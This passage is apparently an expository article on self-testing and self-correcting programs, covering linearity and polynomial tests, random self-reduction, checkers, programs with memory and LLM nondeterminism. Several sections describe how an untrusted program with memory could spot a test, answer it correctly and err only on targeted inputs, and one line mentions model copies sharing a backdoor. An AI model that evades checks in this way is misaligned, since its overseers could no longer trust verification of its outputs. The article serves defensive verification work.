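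The number of queries becomes a problem if the group has many generators. Suppose f takes a list of 1,000 numbers, multiplies each by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. The group of such lists needs 1,000 generators, one for each position. Each run of the generator test takes 1,001 queries, so 487 runs take nearly half a million. The user also has to know f on all 1,000 generators, which amounts to a complete description of f.

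*On self-testing without the generator bottleneck* (Ravikumar and Sivakumar, 1995) shows how to avoid most of this work if a simple rule relates the values of f on different generators. One example is evaluating a polynomial at a fixed point r, where the input is the list of coefficients. The values of f on the generators are then 1, r, r², r³ and so on, and the rule is that each value is r times the one before. Instead of testing 1,000 values separately, the tester can test the value on the first generator and test this rule on random inputs. If the values on the generators are unrelated, there is no such rule to test.

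### Testing low-degree polynomials on random lines

Many functions of interest are nonlinear polynomials of low degree over a finite field. *Robust Characterizations of Polynomials with Applications to Program Testing* (Ronitt Rubinfeld and Madhu Sudan, 1996) gives a test for these. If f is a polynomial of degree d in any number of variables, its values at the points x, x + h, x + 2h and so on along a line follow a polynomial of degree at most d in one variable. Any d + 1 of these values determine the rest, so the tester can query P at d + 2 points on a random line and check whether the last value fits the others.

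For d = 2, the values at four evenly spaced points must satisfy

P(x) − 3P(x + h) + 3P(x + 2h) − P(x + 3h) = 0.

For example, if f(u, v) = uv, x = (2, 3) and h = (1, 5), the four points are (2, 3), (3, 8), (4, 13) and (5, 18), where f has the values 6, 24, 52 and 90. Multiplying these by 1, −3, 3 and −1 and adding gives 6 − 72 + 156 − 90 = 0. For degree d, the multipliers are the binomial coefficients C(d + 1, i) with alternating signs.

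*Lecture Notes on Low Degree Tests* (Goldreich, 2016) proves that a program at distance ε from every polynomial of degree d fails the test with probability at least the smaller of ε/2 and 1/(2(d + 2)²). The number of elements in the field must be a prime greater than 2d. The proof again defines a corrected function by majority vote. Each line through x gives one vote, which is the value at x predicted from d + 1 other points on the line. Because each vote now depends on d + 1 queries, it can differ from the majority with probability up to 2(d + 1)ρ, where ρ is the probability that the program fails the test. Showing that the corrected function is a polynomial requires d + 2 such votes to be right at once, so the guarantee weakens with the square of the degree.

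For d = 10 and ε = 5%, the guaranteed failure rate is 1/288 per test, so 99% confidence takes about 1,300 tests of 12 queries each, or 16,000 queries. Katalin Friedl and Sudan found a better guarantee for a slightly different test, which draws the last point at random from the whole line. Goldreich gives this test's failure rate as at least ε/2 or 0.124, whichever is smaller, if the field is larger than some constant times d. With the same d and ε, about 2,200 queries are enough for the same confidence. Over the field with two elements, a line has only two points, so the method does not work. Testers exist for that case, but the number of queries they need unavoidably grows exponentially with the degree.

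Like the linearity test, the line test shows only that P is close to some polynomial of degree d. To identify which one, the user needs to know f at enough points to determine all its coefficients. A polynomial of degree 10 in 10 variables has C(20, 10) = 184,756 coefficients, so unless some further rule relates them, the problem of many generators recurs and is worse.

### Robust characterisations

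Linearity and low degree are properties of a whole function, but each is equivalent to a long list of small conditions. For linearity, the conditions are that P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y) for every pair x and y. Such a list is a characterisation if a function has the property exactly when it satisfies every condition. The characterisation is robust if any function that satisfies most of the conditions is close to one that satisfies them all. Self-testing requires a robust characterisation because a tester that samples conditions can only learn that most of them hold.

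Some characterisations are not robust. The constant functions modulo n are exactly those with P(x + 1) = P(x) for every x. But a program that returns 0 on the first half of the inputs and 1 on the second half breaks this condition at only two points, where the output changes. If n is a million, the program fails only two of the million possible tests, although it differs from every constant function on at least half the inputs.

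The generator test has the same weakness if used alone. Let f(x) = 2x, and let P return 2x on the first half of the inputs and 2x + 1 on the second half. Half of P's answers are wrong, but it would almost certainly pass because it satisfies P(x + 1) = P(x) + 2 at all but two points. The linearity test catches P easily, since P fails it about 5/8 of the time. In both examples the conditions link only neighbouring inputs, so a program can be consistent within each half but inconsistent between the halves. The linearity test avoids this by comparing points from all over the group, and the line test draws the step h at random for the same reason.

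### Labelled samples as the alternative

Machine learning developers normally estimate a model's error rate by running it on labelled examples it was not trained on. If a model gets all of 300 random examples right, its error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, because a model with an error rate of 1% would get them all right only 4.9% of the time. This method compares P directly with f, so it needs no identity or generator test. Self-testing is unnecessary if the labels are reliable and the examples come from the distribution on which the model will be used.

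For some arithmetic programs, too, a user who has a slow program for f that she trusts can run it on 300 random inputs and use the results as labels. The self-tester is useful if the slow program is too slow even for that, or if it may share P's mistakes. The self-tester can also achieve much higher precision, because its queries take only the running time of P. Ruling out an error rate of one in a million with labels alone takes about three million labels. After enough linearity tests modulo n, the single value f(1) is sufficient.

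For many tasks given to trained models, reliable labels are scarce or don't exist. The outcome may not have happened yet, or the question may be too hard for human labelers. Labels can also be wrong. If 3% are wrong, even a perfect model appears to have a 3% error rate, and the sample is of little use for measuring error rates much below that.

But a task without labels often has no suitable identity either. The linearity test needs inputs that can be added, and adding two tax returns is meaningless. Developers can still test for weaker kinds of consistency, such as whether a model gives the same verdict when the lines of a return are reordered. A model that labels every return "not fraudulent" always passes this test, just as the program that returns 3x passes the linearity test, so ruling it out still requires some labelled examples. For linearity modulo n, one labelled example is enough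 because a theorem limits what a consistent program can compute. Developers also run consistency tests on language models, but without a comparable theorem, a high pass rate doesn't bound the error rate.

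## Self-correction: recovering right answers by random self-reduction

Even if a self-tester has shown that δ is low, a user cannot be sure that P is right on the one input x she needs. A self-corrector therefore queries P at random inputs and computes f(x) from the answers. This works only if f has a random self-reduction, which not every function has.

### The definition

A random self-reduction needs a rule for choosing the queries and a rule for recovering f(x) from the answers. Feigenbaum and Fortnow, in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, give a general definition. Let r be a string of random bits. The query functions turn x and r into k queries y₁, …, y_k, and the recovery function φ combines the answers. All of these functions must run in polynomial time and satisfy two conditions:

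1. For every x, φ(x, r, f(y₁), …, f(y_k)) equals f(x) for at least 3/4 of the strings r.
2. For each i, the distribution of y_i is the same for all inputs x of the same length.

In the standard correctors, φ is right for every r, and each query is equally likely to be any input.

Condition 2 applies to each query separately, so the queries may depend on one another, and they usually do. In the corrector for addition, the two queries sum to (x, y), but each one alone is a random pair. Each query therefore gets a wrong answer with probability δ, and by the union bound at least one of the k queries does so with probability at most kδ. A majority vote works whenever δ is below 1/(2k).

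Feigenbaum and Fortnow also allow adaptive reductions, in which later queries depend on earlier answers. A wrong answer may make later queries non-uniform, but the bound of kδ still holds for a static program. If a correct program answered the queries instead of P, each of the k queries would be uniform, so with probability at least 1 − kδ they would all miss P's errors. In that case P gives the same answers, and the run with P is identical when it uses the same random choices.

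Definitions differ on how fast φ must be. In complexity theory, where f is usually very hard to compute, φ only has to run in polynomial time. That requirement is trivial for a function like multiplication, because φ could compute f itself without using the answers. *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* therefore follows Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld in requiring φ to be asymptotically faster than computing f.

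### Linear functions and products

If f is linear, then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for every r. The corrector draws r at random and computes P(x + r) − P(r). Suppose f(x) = 7x modulo 100, and P is wrong on 5 of the 100 inputs. One of these is 13, where P returns 0 instead of 91. With r = 40, the corrector computes P(53) − P(40) = 71 − 80 = −9, which is 91 modulo 100. A trial can err only if r or 13 + r is one of the five bad inputs, which is true for at most ten values of r. So with δ = 0.05, each trial errs with probability at most 0.1, wherever the five errors are. This is the same bound as in the addition example, so the same majority vote works.

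The reduction requires x + r to be a valid input. If the inputs are lists of n zeros and ones and the arithmetic is not modulo 2, adding a random list can turn a 1 into a 2. *Local Correction of Linear Functions over the Boolean Cube* (2024) gives correctors for this case that tolerate error rates up to nearly 1/4 and use roughly log n queries, which is close to the fewest possible. Real numbers pose a different problem, because there is no uniform distribution over all of them.

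Multiplication modulo n is linear in each of its two numbers, so the corrector splits both. It writes x as x₁ + x₂ and y as y₁ + y₂, with x₁ and y₁ random, and adds up four answers:

P(x₁, y₁) + P(x₁, y₂) + P(x₂, y₁) + P(x₂, y₂).

Splitting only x would take two queries, but both would have y as the second number, and an attacker could make P wrong on every product that involves y. With four queries per trial, a program with δ = 1/16 gives the right total in at least 3/4 of trials. Warmbrand sets the number of trials at 12 ln(1/β), where β is the permitted probability of failure, so a β of one in a million takes 166 trials, or 664 queries.

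Adding ordinary whole numbers can produce carries, which the corrector must subtract. With 4-bit numbers, for instance, 5 can be split as 9 + 12 − 16 and 3 as 10 + 9 − 16. Multiplying 9 and 12 each by 10 and 9 gives 90, 81, 120 and 108, which add up to 399. The carries account for 16 · 3 + 16 · 5 + 16 · 16 = 384 of this, and subtracting them leaves 15, the product of 5 and 3.

Such correctors are useful in cryptographic hardware. An attacker who holds a device can disturb its power supply to cause a wrong result, and one faulty signature from a common version of RSA can be enough to reveal the secret key. *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* replaces operations such as modular multiplication with randomised queries and a majority vote. Because the device then works on random numbers instead of the secret ones, an attacker who measures its power consumption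 also learns less. In the paper's tests, this reduced the leakage by two orders of magnitude.

### An addition example that an attacker can defeat

The addition example that Goldwasser and colleagues use doesn't meet condition 2. To compute x + y with a random u, their corrector has P do all the arithmetic:

C(x, +, y) = P(P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u)).

They assume that the 15% of inputs on which P is wrong are chosen independently at random, so all three calls are right with probability 0.85³, or about 61%. A trial therefore errs about 39% of the time, rather than the 45% that the union bound allows, and about 530 trials are enough for an error rate of one in a million, instead of 2,800. Their own bound on the final error also includes a term for errors that happen to cluster on these calls. That term shrinks as n grows, but running more trials doesn't reduce it.

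Besides corrupting the additions that begin with x, an attacker can defeat this corrector by corrupting a diagonal of P's addition table. The outer call adds x + u to y − u. These total x + y for every u, so the call always falls on the diagonal of pairs with that sum. Suppose n is 1,000 and an attacker makes P wrong on every pair whose sum should be 500. That is 1,000 of the million pairs, or 0.1%, far less than 15%. But C is wrong in every trial for each of these pairs, so a majority vote doesn't help.

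The fully randomised corrector can also be written as P(x + r, y + s) − P(r, s), with r and s drawn independently. Each of its two queries is uniform over all million pairs, so the attack on the diagonal spoils at most 0.2% of its trials for any x and y. The methods Goldwasser and colleagues develop for trained models also avoid this weakness, because each query on its own has the same distribution as ordinary inputs.

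### Polynomials and the permanent

Lipton's corrector handles any polynomial f of total degree d over a finite field with at least d + 2 elements:

1. Draw a random direction h.
2. Query P at x + h, x + 2h, …, x + (d + 1)h.
3. Find the polynomial q of degree at most d, in one variable t, that takes these values at t = 1, …, d + 1. Output q(0).

Along the line x + th, f is a polynomial in t of degree at most d, and its value at t = 0 is f(x). Since d + 1 values determine such a polynomial, interpolating the program's answers at d + 1 nonzero values of t recovers f(x) if all the answers are right. Each query x + th is uniform because th is uniform for every nonzero t. Feigenbaum and Fortnow trace the construction to work by Beaver and Feigenbaum, who used it to let a user consult several powerful machines without revealing her input to any of them.

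In the line test example, f(u, v) = uv, x = (2, 3) and h = (1, 5), so the corrector queries (3, 8), (4, 13) and (5, 18), where f is 24, 52 and 90. For d = 2, the interpolation formula is q(0) = 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3), which gives 72 − 156 + 90 = 6, the value of f at (2, 3). The corrector uses this result in place of P(x), whereas the line test uses the same formula to compare P(x) with the other answers.

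Sudan, Redlich and Saraf (2007), in *Lecture 16*, bound the probability that a trial is wrong by (d + 1)δ, where d + 1 is the number of queries per trial and δ is the fraction of inputs on which the program is wrong. If δ is at most 1/(3(d + 1)), a trial is right with probability at least 2/3. For d = 10, this allows an error rate of about 3%. A program that is wrong on 5% of inputs is too faulty for this guarantee, because with 11 queries per trial, up to 55% of trials could be wrong.

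The best-known application is the permanent of an n × n matrix. To compute it, one chooses one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplies the chosen entries, and adds up the products for all n! ways of choosing:

perm(A) = Σ_π a_{1,π(1)} · a_{2,π(2)} · … · a_{n,π(n)},

where π runs over all the orderings of the columns. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant is ad − bc, and in general it differs from the permanent only in the signs of the terms. There are fast algorithms for the determinant, but the best known ones for the permanent take exponential time. Every term multiplies n entries, so the permanent is a polynomial of degree n in n² variables. To find perm(M), the corrector draws a random matrix X, queries P at M + X, M + 2X, …, M + (n + 1)X, and interpolates.

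For n = 50, this takes 51 queries and tolerates an error rate of 1/153, or 0.65%. University of Washington course notes use this threshold, with entries modulo a prime larger than 3(n + 1). The user prepares 51 matrices of 2,500 entries each and does one interpolation, while computing the permanent directly would take more than 10^16 steps.

However, a fast, mostly correct program for large permanents probably doesn't exist. Computing the permanent is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Because of the corrector, computing it for most matrices modulo a suitable prime is about as hard as computing it for all of them. Complexity theorists mainly use this result as evidence that the permanent is hard to compute on average.

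### Tolerating error rates close to one half

Lipton's corrector uses only as many answers as it needs to determine q, so a single wrong answer can make a trial fail. It can tolerate more errors if it queries additional points on the line and looks for the polynomial that agrees with most of the answers. Suppose it makes N queries and gets at most e wrong answers. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points, so if N ≥ d + 1 + 2e, only one such polynomial can fit all but e of the answers.

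Trying every possible set of wrong answers would take too long. The Berlekamp–Welch algorithm, which comes from the theory of error-correcting codes, avoids this search. Let p(t) be the true polynomial on the line and a(t) P's answer at point t. Let Z(t) be the product of (t − u) over all the points u where P is wrong. Then for every queried t,

Z(t) · a(t) = Z(t) · p(t),

because either a(t) is right or Z(t) is 0. The right-hand side is a polynomial W of degree at most d + e. The algorithm doesn't know Z or W, but W(t) = Z(t) · a(t) is a linear equation in their coefficients. It solves the N equations, one for each query, and divides W by Z to get p.

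For example, let p(t) = 2t + 3, and suppose P answers 5, 7, 4 and 11 at t = 1, 2, 3 and 4. The third answer is wrong and should be 9. With d = 1 and e = 1, four queries are enough. Solving the equations gives Z(t) = t − 3 and W(t) = 2t² − 3t − 9. Z is zero at t = 3, where the error is, and W/Z is 2t + 3, so the corrected answer is p(0) = 3.

The equations may have other solutions, but MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Berlekamp-Welch Algorithm* shows that every solution with nonzero Z gives p. For any such solution, the polynomial W − Z · p has degree at most d + e. It is 0 at every point where P is right, and there are at least N − e ≥ d + e + 1 of these points, so it is 0 everywhere.

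Gemmell, Lipton and colleagues brought this kind of decoding to self-correction in *Self Testing / Correcting for Polynomials and for Approximate Functions* (1991). It can handle the program that computed a polynomial of degree 10 and was wrong on 5% of inputs. With 44 points on a line, the decoder can correct up to 16 wrong answers, and the expected number is 2.2. By Markov's inequality, which uses only the expected number, the chance of 17 or more wrong answers is at most 2.2/17, or about 13%.

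On a line, this method works only up to an error rate of about 1/4, no matter how many points it uses. The direction h determines all the queries, so an attacker can concentrate the errors on certain lines. For a chosen x, the attacker can corrupt just over half of the points on just over half of the lines through x. Decoding at x then fails more than half the time, although little more than a quarter of all inputs are corrupted.

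Gemmell and Sudan's *Highly resilient correctors for polynomials* (1992) gets past this limit by using random curves, x + th + t²k with both h and k random, instead of lines. Any two points on such a curve are independent, so the number of wrong answers is usually close to δN. The polynomial along the curve has degree 2d, so correction takes some extra queries. For d = 10 and δ = 40%, the decoder can correct up to 114 errors with 250 queries. The expected number of errors is 100, and by Chebyshev's inequality the chance of 115 or more is at most 27%. A majority vote over enough curves makes the failure rate as low as the user likes. This works for any δ below 1/2, given enough queries and a large enough field.

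If P is wrong on half of the inputs, it could agree with a different polynomial on all of that half, and no method could determine from P alone which polynomial was f. At higher error rates, a decoder can still return a short list of candidates, but the user needs other information about f to choose from it. *Unique Decoding of Reed–Solomon and Related Codes for Semi-Adversarial Errors* (Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the Guruswami–Sudan algorithm as the state of the art for producing such lists over the past quarter century.

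### Programs that are right on only a few inputs

For matrix multiplication, Freivalds' test supplies this information. A user who can recognise the right product when she sees it doesn't need a majority vote, so it is enough for some trials to succeed. Asadi, Golovnev and colleagues (2022), in *Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions via Additive Combinatorics*, use this to correct programs that are right on only a small share α of inputs, such as 1%. (In terms of the error rate, α is 1 − δ.)

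If P is right on 99% of pairs of matrices, the corrector for products works without change. It splits A and B into random parts, and all four answers are right at least 96% of the time. If α, the fraction of pairs P gets right, is low, repeating this may never succeed. Asadi and colleagues give an example with entries modulo 2. P returns the right product if the top-left entry of A is 0, and returns a matrix of zeros otherwise. This P is right on at least half of all pairs, but if A has a 1 in that position, any set of matrices that add up to A must include one with a 1 there. So in every trial, P returns zeros for at least one of the parts.

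The solution is to change the input before splitting it. In the example, the user can add 1 to the top-left entry of A, correct the product for the new matrix, and subtract the effect of the change, which is easy to compute. Asadi and colleagues extend this to programs whose errors have no visible pattern, using additive combinatorics, the study of sums of elements of large sets. Suppose that, for a fixed A, P is right on a share α of the matrices B. Bogolyubov's lemma states that sums of four matrices on which P is right cover a large subspace V, a set closed under addition. Asadi and colleagues prove that if a member of V is split at random into four matrices that sum to it, P is right on all four with probability at least α⁵.

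If B is outside V, the corrector adds a random matrix R of low rank, meaning that a few of its columns determine the rest. B + R may then be in V. The corrector computes A(B + R) from four queries, checks the result with Freivalds' test, and subtracts AR, which it can compute quickly because R has low rank. It doesn't need to know what V is. The full proof applies the same method to A.

The running time is P's own multiplied by a factor that doesn't depend on the size of the matrices but is far too large for practical correction. If the field has at least 2/α elements, the factor is proportional to 1/(βα⁴), where β is the permitted failure probability. This expression is 10^10 when α and β are both 1%. For smaller fields, the factor is exp(O(log⁵(1/α)))/β, which would have about 900 digits for α = 1% even if the hidden constant were 1. Still, the theorem shows that a fast algorithm for 1%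 of matrix products would imply one for all products that is slower only by a constant factor.

The next case is a linear problem, where P is supposed to compute Mx for a fixed n × n matrix M and any vector x. Computing Mx directly takes about n² steps, and checking a single product without a quantum computer seems to take as long, so Freivalds' test doesn't help. The user also needs access to M, because the same program can be right on some inputs for many different matrices. For example, a program that always returns zeros is right on a fraction 1/q of inputs for every matrix with exactly one nonzero row, where q is the size of the field, so its answers can't determine Mx.

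*Improved Quantum Random Self-Reduction for Linear Problems* (Asadi, Hirahara and Shimizu, 2026) gives a faster corrector for quantum computers. It produces a short list of candidates for Mx. To choose between two candidates, it finds a position where they differ and computes only that entry of Mx from one row of M. It also splits x into parts and uses quantum search to look for places where the answers for the parts don't add up to the answer for the whole. Each mismatch it finds enlarges the set of inputs it can correct. If P takes about n steps per query, the corrector takes about n^(4/3) steps, compared with n^(3/2) for the previous quantum method. For n = 10^6, ignoring constants and logarithms, this is roughly 10^8 steps instead of 10^9, while direct computation takes 10^12.

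According to the September 2026 paper, ChatGPT 5.5 suggested the algorithm and the proof strategy, and the three researchers then verified and simplified them. The method requires P to run as part of a quantum circuit, so it can't correct a program on an ordinary server. Hirahara and Shimizu had already shown that, without quantum computation, any corrector faster than n² over small fields needs extra information about M and P, supplied in advance.

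### From a tester and a corrector to a checker

A corrector does not detect when P is too faulty to correct. For example, if P returns 3x instead of 2x, then P(x + r) − P(r) is 3x for every r, so all the votes agree on the wrong answer.

This is why the checker that Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld build from a tester and a corrector runs the tester first. It outputs "correct" only if P passes and the corrector's result equals P(x). Suppose the tester fails programs with error rate δ₂ or more, the corrector works for every error rate below δ₂, and each goes wrong with probability at most β. The proof considers three cases:

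- If P is right everywhere, it passes the test and the corrector returns P(x), except with probability at most 2β.
- If P(x) is wrong and δ is at least δ₂, the tester fails P, except with probability at most β.
- If P(x) is wrong and δ is below δ₂, the tester may give either verdict. If P passes, the corrector returns f(x), which differs from P(x), except with probability at most β.

Setting β to 2^(−k−1) gives Blum and Kannan's definition of a checker with confidence parameter k. The proof does not use the tester's lower threshold δ₁, since the definition requires acceptance only for programs that are right everywhere. But δ₁ matters in practice, because a tester with a very low δ₁ may reject programs that the corrector could have used.

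For modular multiplication, Warmbrand's tester fails programs with an error rate of 1/16 or more, and his corrector works up to the same rate. With β at one in a million, the tester takes about 53,500 queries and the corrector takes 664 per input. The user has to run the tester only once for each program and input size, and can then correct any number of inputs. Checking P's own answer on an input takes one more query than correcting it. One test is enough only if P is static, because its result doesn't apply to the error rate of a program that changes its behaviour afterwards.

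## Programs that remember earlier queries or answer at random

All the tests and correctors described so far require P to be static. In *Designing Checkers for Programs that Run in Parallel*, Rubinfeld (1996) builds this requirement into the definition of a checker by treating P as an oracle, a black box that computes a fixed function. In *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Babai, Fortnow and Lund contrast an oracle with an interactive proof's prover, whose answers may depend on earlier questions. A program that stores data between calls resembles such a prover, as does a chat model, which receives the earlier turns of a conversation with each new question.

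### How memory defeats a corrector

Suppose f is linear modulo n, and P answers the first query of each session correctly but subtracts a constant c from every later answer. A user who tests P with single queries, each in a new session, finds no errors. But the corrector sends x + r and then r in the same session, so it computes

P(x + r) − P(r) = f(x + r) − (f(r) − c) = f(x) + c.

With f(x) = 7x modulo 100, c = 5, x = 13 and r = 40, this is 71 − 75, which is 96 modulo 100. The right answer is 91. The error is the same for every r, so every trial gives 96 and a majority vote doesn't help.

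The linearity test also misses this fault if the tester sends x, y and x + y in that order. P(x) + P(y) is then f(x) + f(y) − c, which equals the third answer, f(x + y) − c. The generator test would detect the fault, because it compares the first answer with the second. But a program with memory could identify that test from its two queries, which differ by 1, and answer both correctly.

Memory also allows a targeted attack. Each of the corrector's queries is uniform on its own, but the first minus the second is x. A program that stores the first query can compute x and add an error only if x is the input the attacker chose. Two independent random queries differ by that input with probability 1/n, so for large n a tester would almost never trigger the fault.

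### Remedies and what they assume

A simple precaution is to send the queries in random order. If r goes first, the program that subtracts c from its second answer makes the corrector return f(x) − c instead of f(x) + c. The trials then disagree, which warns the user, although none of them gives the right answer. The linearity test now fails whenever x + y goes first, which happens a third of the time. The precaution works only if adding c and subtracting c have different effects, which is false modulo 2, and if P isn't targeting a particular input. A program that attacks only x = 13 can compute whether the first query minus the second is 13 or −13, and choose the sign of its error accordingly.

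A fresh session for each query is a better remedy, because P then has no earlier queries to remember. The program in the example would then answer every query correctly. The user must be able to return P to its starting state, which is easy on her own computer but hard to confirm on someone else's server, which might link her sessions through her account. Even a program that stores nothing could read the clock and change its behaviour after a certain date.

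Babai and colleagues describe a method that uses two copies of P that cannot communicate. The user sends all m of her queries to the first copy, then picks one at random and sends it to the second. The second copy receives only one query in the round, so its answer cannot depend on the others, and it acts as a fixed function g for that round. If the first copy's answers all match g, the user gets the same result as she would from a static program. If any differ from g, the two copies disagree on the repeated query with probability at least 1/m.

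In the example, m is 2 and each trial exposes P with probability 1/2, so P passes all 20 trials with a probability of about one in a million. The guarantee is much weaker for large m. Warmbrand's tester and corrector for modular multiplication together make about 54,000 queries. By this bound alone, reducing the probability of passing to one in a million would take about 750,000 rounds, or 40 billion queries.

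The bound holds in each round regardless of earlier rounds, so the copies may communicate between rounds. But g can change from one round to the next. For example, both copies could compute 2x for the first thousand rounds and 3x afterwards, and the user would see no mismatch. Each round therefore needs its own self-test, or the user must mix test rounds with real ones so that the copies cannot detect when testing has ended.

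Another option is to send each query to a different copy. No copy can then compute x, which rules out the targeted attack. But the copies may compute different functions, and if the second always subtracts c from its answer, the corrector still returns f(x) + c. This is a reason to assign the queries to the copies at random. The linearity test in *Three-player entangled XOR games are NP-hard to approximate* (2013) does this by picking three players at random to receive x, y and x + y.

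### Hiding the input and hiding the test

Research on privacy led to similar methods. In *On Hiding Information from an Oracle*, Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian (1989) consider a user who wants f(x) but cannot compute it, and who can ask a more powerful party for f(y) at any y. They ask whether she can turn x into a query that doesn't let the other party infer x, and still recover f(x) from the answer. Doing so is called instance hiding. A random self-reduction achieves it if each query goes to a separate copy of P.

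According to *Encrypted Queries to Multiple Oracles* (1990), the main result of Abadi and colleagues was a limit on instance hiding with a single oracle. If f is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check), a polynomial-time user cannot get f(x) from the oracle without revealing more about x than its length, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. Beaver and Feigenbaum later showed that every function has an instance-hiding scheme with several oracles that cannot communicate.

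An oracle can return wrong values without knowing x, so hiding x doesn't guarantee a right answer. *Hiding Instances in Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* (Beaver, Feigenbaum and Shoup, 1991) adds proof systems in which the user either obtains f(x) or rejects, except with small probability, even if the provers misbehave. The messages sent to each prover also have the same distribution for every input of a given length.

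Their construction uses the same queries as Lipton's corrector. For a yes/no function f of n bits, the user works with a polynomial of degree at most n that agrees with f on all inputs made of zeros and ones. She sends each of the n + 1 queries to a separate pair of provers. One prover in each pair returns the polynomial's value, and the two together prove to her that it is correct. A 50-bit input takes 51 pairs, or 102 provers. The provers must stay physically separate, because if they colluded they could work out the user's input or persuade her to accept a wrong value.

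*Program Result Checking against Adaptive Programs and in Cryptographic Settings* (Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, 1989) had already studied how to check programs with memory. Beaver and colleagues describe their "private/adaptive checker" as a restricted instance-hiding proof system, in which the user asks only for values of f. Copies of P can therefore act as the provers, and nobody has to write a program that produces proofs. As in any such system, the copies must not communicate.

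Uniform queries also prevent a program without memory from detecting a test. The linearity test and the corrector both send uniform queries, so the program errs equally often on queries from either, even if P's author knows exactly how the tester works. This protection is lost if the user sends x directly, because real inputs may look different from random ones.

The queries don't have to be uniform over all inputs. Rubinfeld gives a checker for functions that depend only on how many 1s the input contains, such as majority. It shuffles the bits of x and checks that P's answer stays the same. The shuffled queries reveal the number of 1s in x, but the checker also tests P on shuffled strings with every possible number of 1s, and it knows the right answers for these strings. Among strings with the same number of 1s as x, the test queries and the real queries have the same distribution.

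### When P answers at random

A program may also give different answers to the same query because it makes random choices. If P makes fresh random choices for each query and has no memory, δ becomes the probability that P errs on a random input, taken over both the input and P's choices. The bounds for self-correctors don't change, because the union bound uses only the probability that each query gets a wrong answer.

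If P answers at random, the user must pass the checker the answer she received, since another call to P at x may return a different one. The requirement that a checker accept programs that are right everywhere must also allow for occasional errors. For example, the check of a "no" answer for graph isomorphism rejects P after a single mistake. If P is right 99% of the time on every input, a check with 20 rounds would still reject it in about 18% of runs.

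Sampling P repeatedly at x and taking the most common answer removes some random errors. If P is right at x with probability 0.9 and the samples are independent, a majority of 21 samples is almost always right. But repeated sampling finds P's most likely answer, which may not be f(x). If P returns the same wrong answer at x with probability 0.9, taking more samples makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Majority voting over a language model's sampled answers has the same limit.

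A self-corrector can remove both kinds of error. Suppose P is always wrong on 5% of inputs and is wrong 5% of the time on each of the others, so its overall error rate δ is 9.75%. If the corrector repeats each query three times and takes the majority answer, the error rate falls to about 5.7%. More repetitions bring it closer to 5% but no lower, because P is always wrong on that 5% of inputs. The corrector can correct these remaining errors by querying P on random inputs, because 5% is well within the error rate it can tolerate.

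If P makes one random choice for a whole session, its answers are no longer independent. Suppose P flips a coin at the start of each session and then computes either 2x or 3x throughout. P always passes the linearity test, although no single linear function describes it across all sessions. If f(x) = 2x, P fails the generator test in about half the sessions.

*Toward Probabilistic Checking against Non-Signaling Strategies with Constant Locality* (2020) discusses a more general kind of correlation. The answers may depend on one another, but the distribution of answers to any set of queries must not depend on which other queries the user sends. The paper cites an earlier theorem for functions with one-bit outputs and up to k queries at once. If P fails the linearity test with probability ε, self-correction gives answers distributed almost like those of a linear function of this generalised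 kind, which may be a random mixture like the one in the example. The difference between the two distributions is at most ε times a factor that may grow exponentially with k.

### Why language models vary at temperature zero

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually by drawing each token from a probability distribution. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same output. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero on the model Qwen3-235B produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

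The underlying cause is that a computer rounds the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the processor divides up its sums, so the final digits of a result depend on how busy the server is. Occasionally this changes which token is most probable, and the rest of the text then diverges. Another common explanation is that the order varies because the processor's cores finish at unpredictable times, but Thinking Machines Lab found that this is not the main reason, because the same batch of requests gives the same result each time.

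To the user, this makes P a randomised program, because she can't see or control the other requests. Servers can also have a form of memory, since they often store intermediate results for a prompt and reuse them when a later prompt begins the same way. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's numerical scores for the next token with and without this reuse. In the default mode of vLLM, a widely used inference engine (software that runs trained models), the scores matched exactly in only 3 of 14 comparisons on Llama 3.1 8B. A mismatch may be as small as one bit and need not change the text, but it means an earlier request affected a later calculation.

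Engines can prevent batching from causing variation if they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, but this is slower. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with a first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that such methods can reduce a server's throughput by up to 74%. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needs determinism can slow the whole batch, cutting throughput by 56% in one example. The paper suggests that this may be why deterministic inference is largely confined to debugging and verification.

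Zhao and colleagues propose a faster system called CoRun. It processes each prompt separately, then pads the batch to a fixed size while generating the output, so that the processor always divides up the sums in the same way. One generation step for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with standard methods, 88.4 with the usual deterministic ones and 32.6 with CoRun. The guarantee applies only while the hardware, software and configuration stay the same. After an upgrade, P may be a slightly different function, so earlier self-tests no longer strictly apply.

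Existing deterministic modes don't always work, either. Qin and colleagues tested four configurations of the modes in vLLM and SGLang, another popular engine. On the model Gemma 3 4B, all four gave some mismatches when the batch size changed, when the engine split the prompt differently and when it reused stored results. Their engine, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also formally proved that batching and stored results do not affect its scores, assuming that some components, such as the compiler, work correctly. Vosti is faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but slower than SGLang's, and slower than both engines' default modes.

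Nondeterminism also makes it harder to detect tampering by comparing the outputs of two copies. In the Thinking Machines Lab experiment, the most common text appeared in 78 of the 1,000 runs, so two honest copies would produce identical texts less than 8% of the time, and a mismatch would be no evidence of tampering. Comparing short answers, such as fraud labels, would cause fewer false alarms. With a deterministic engine, the user could compare whole texts, but two copies with the same backdoor would still give the same wrong answer.

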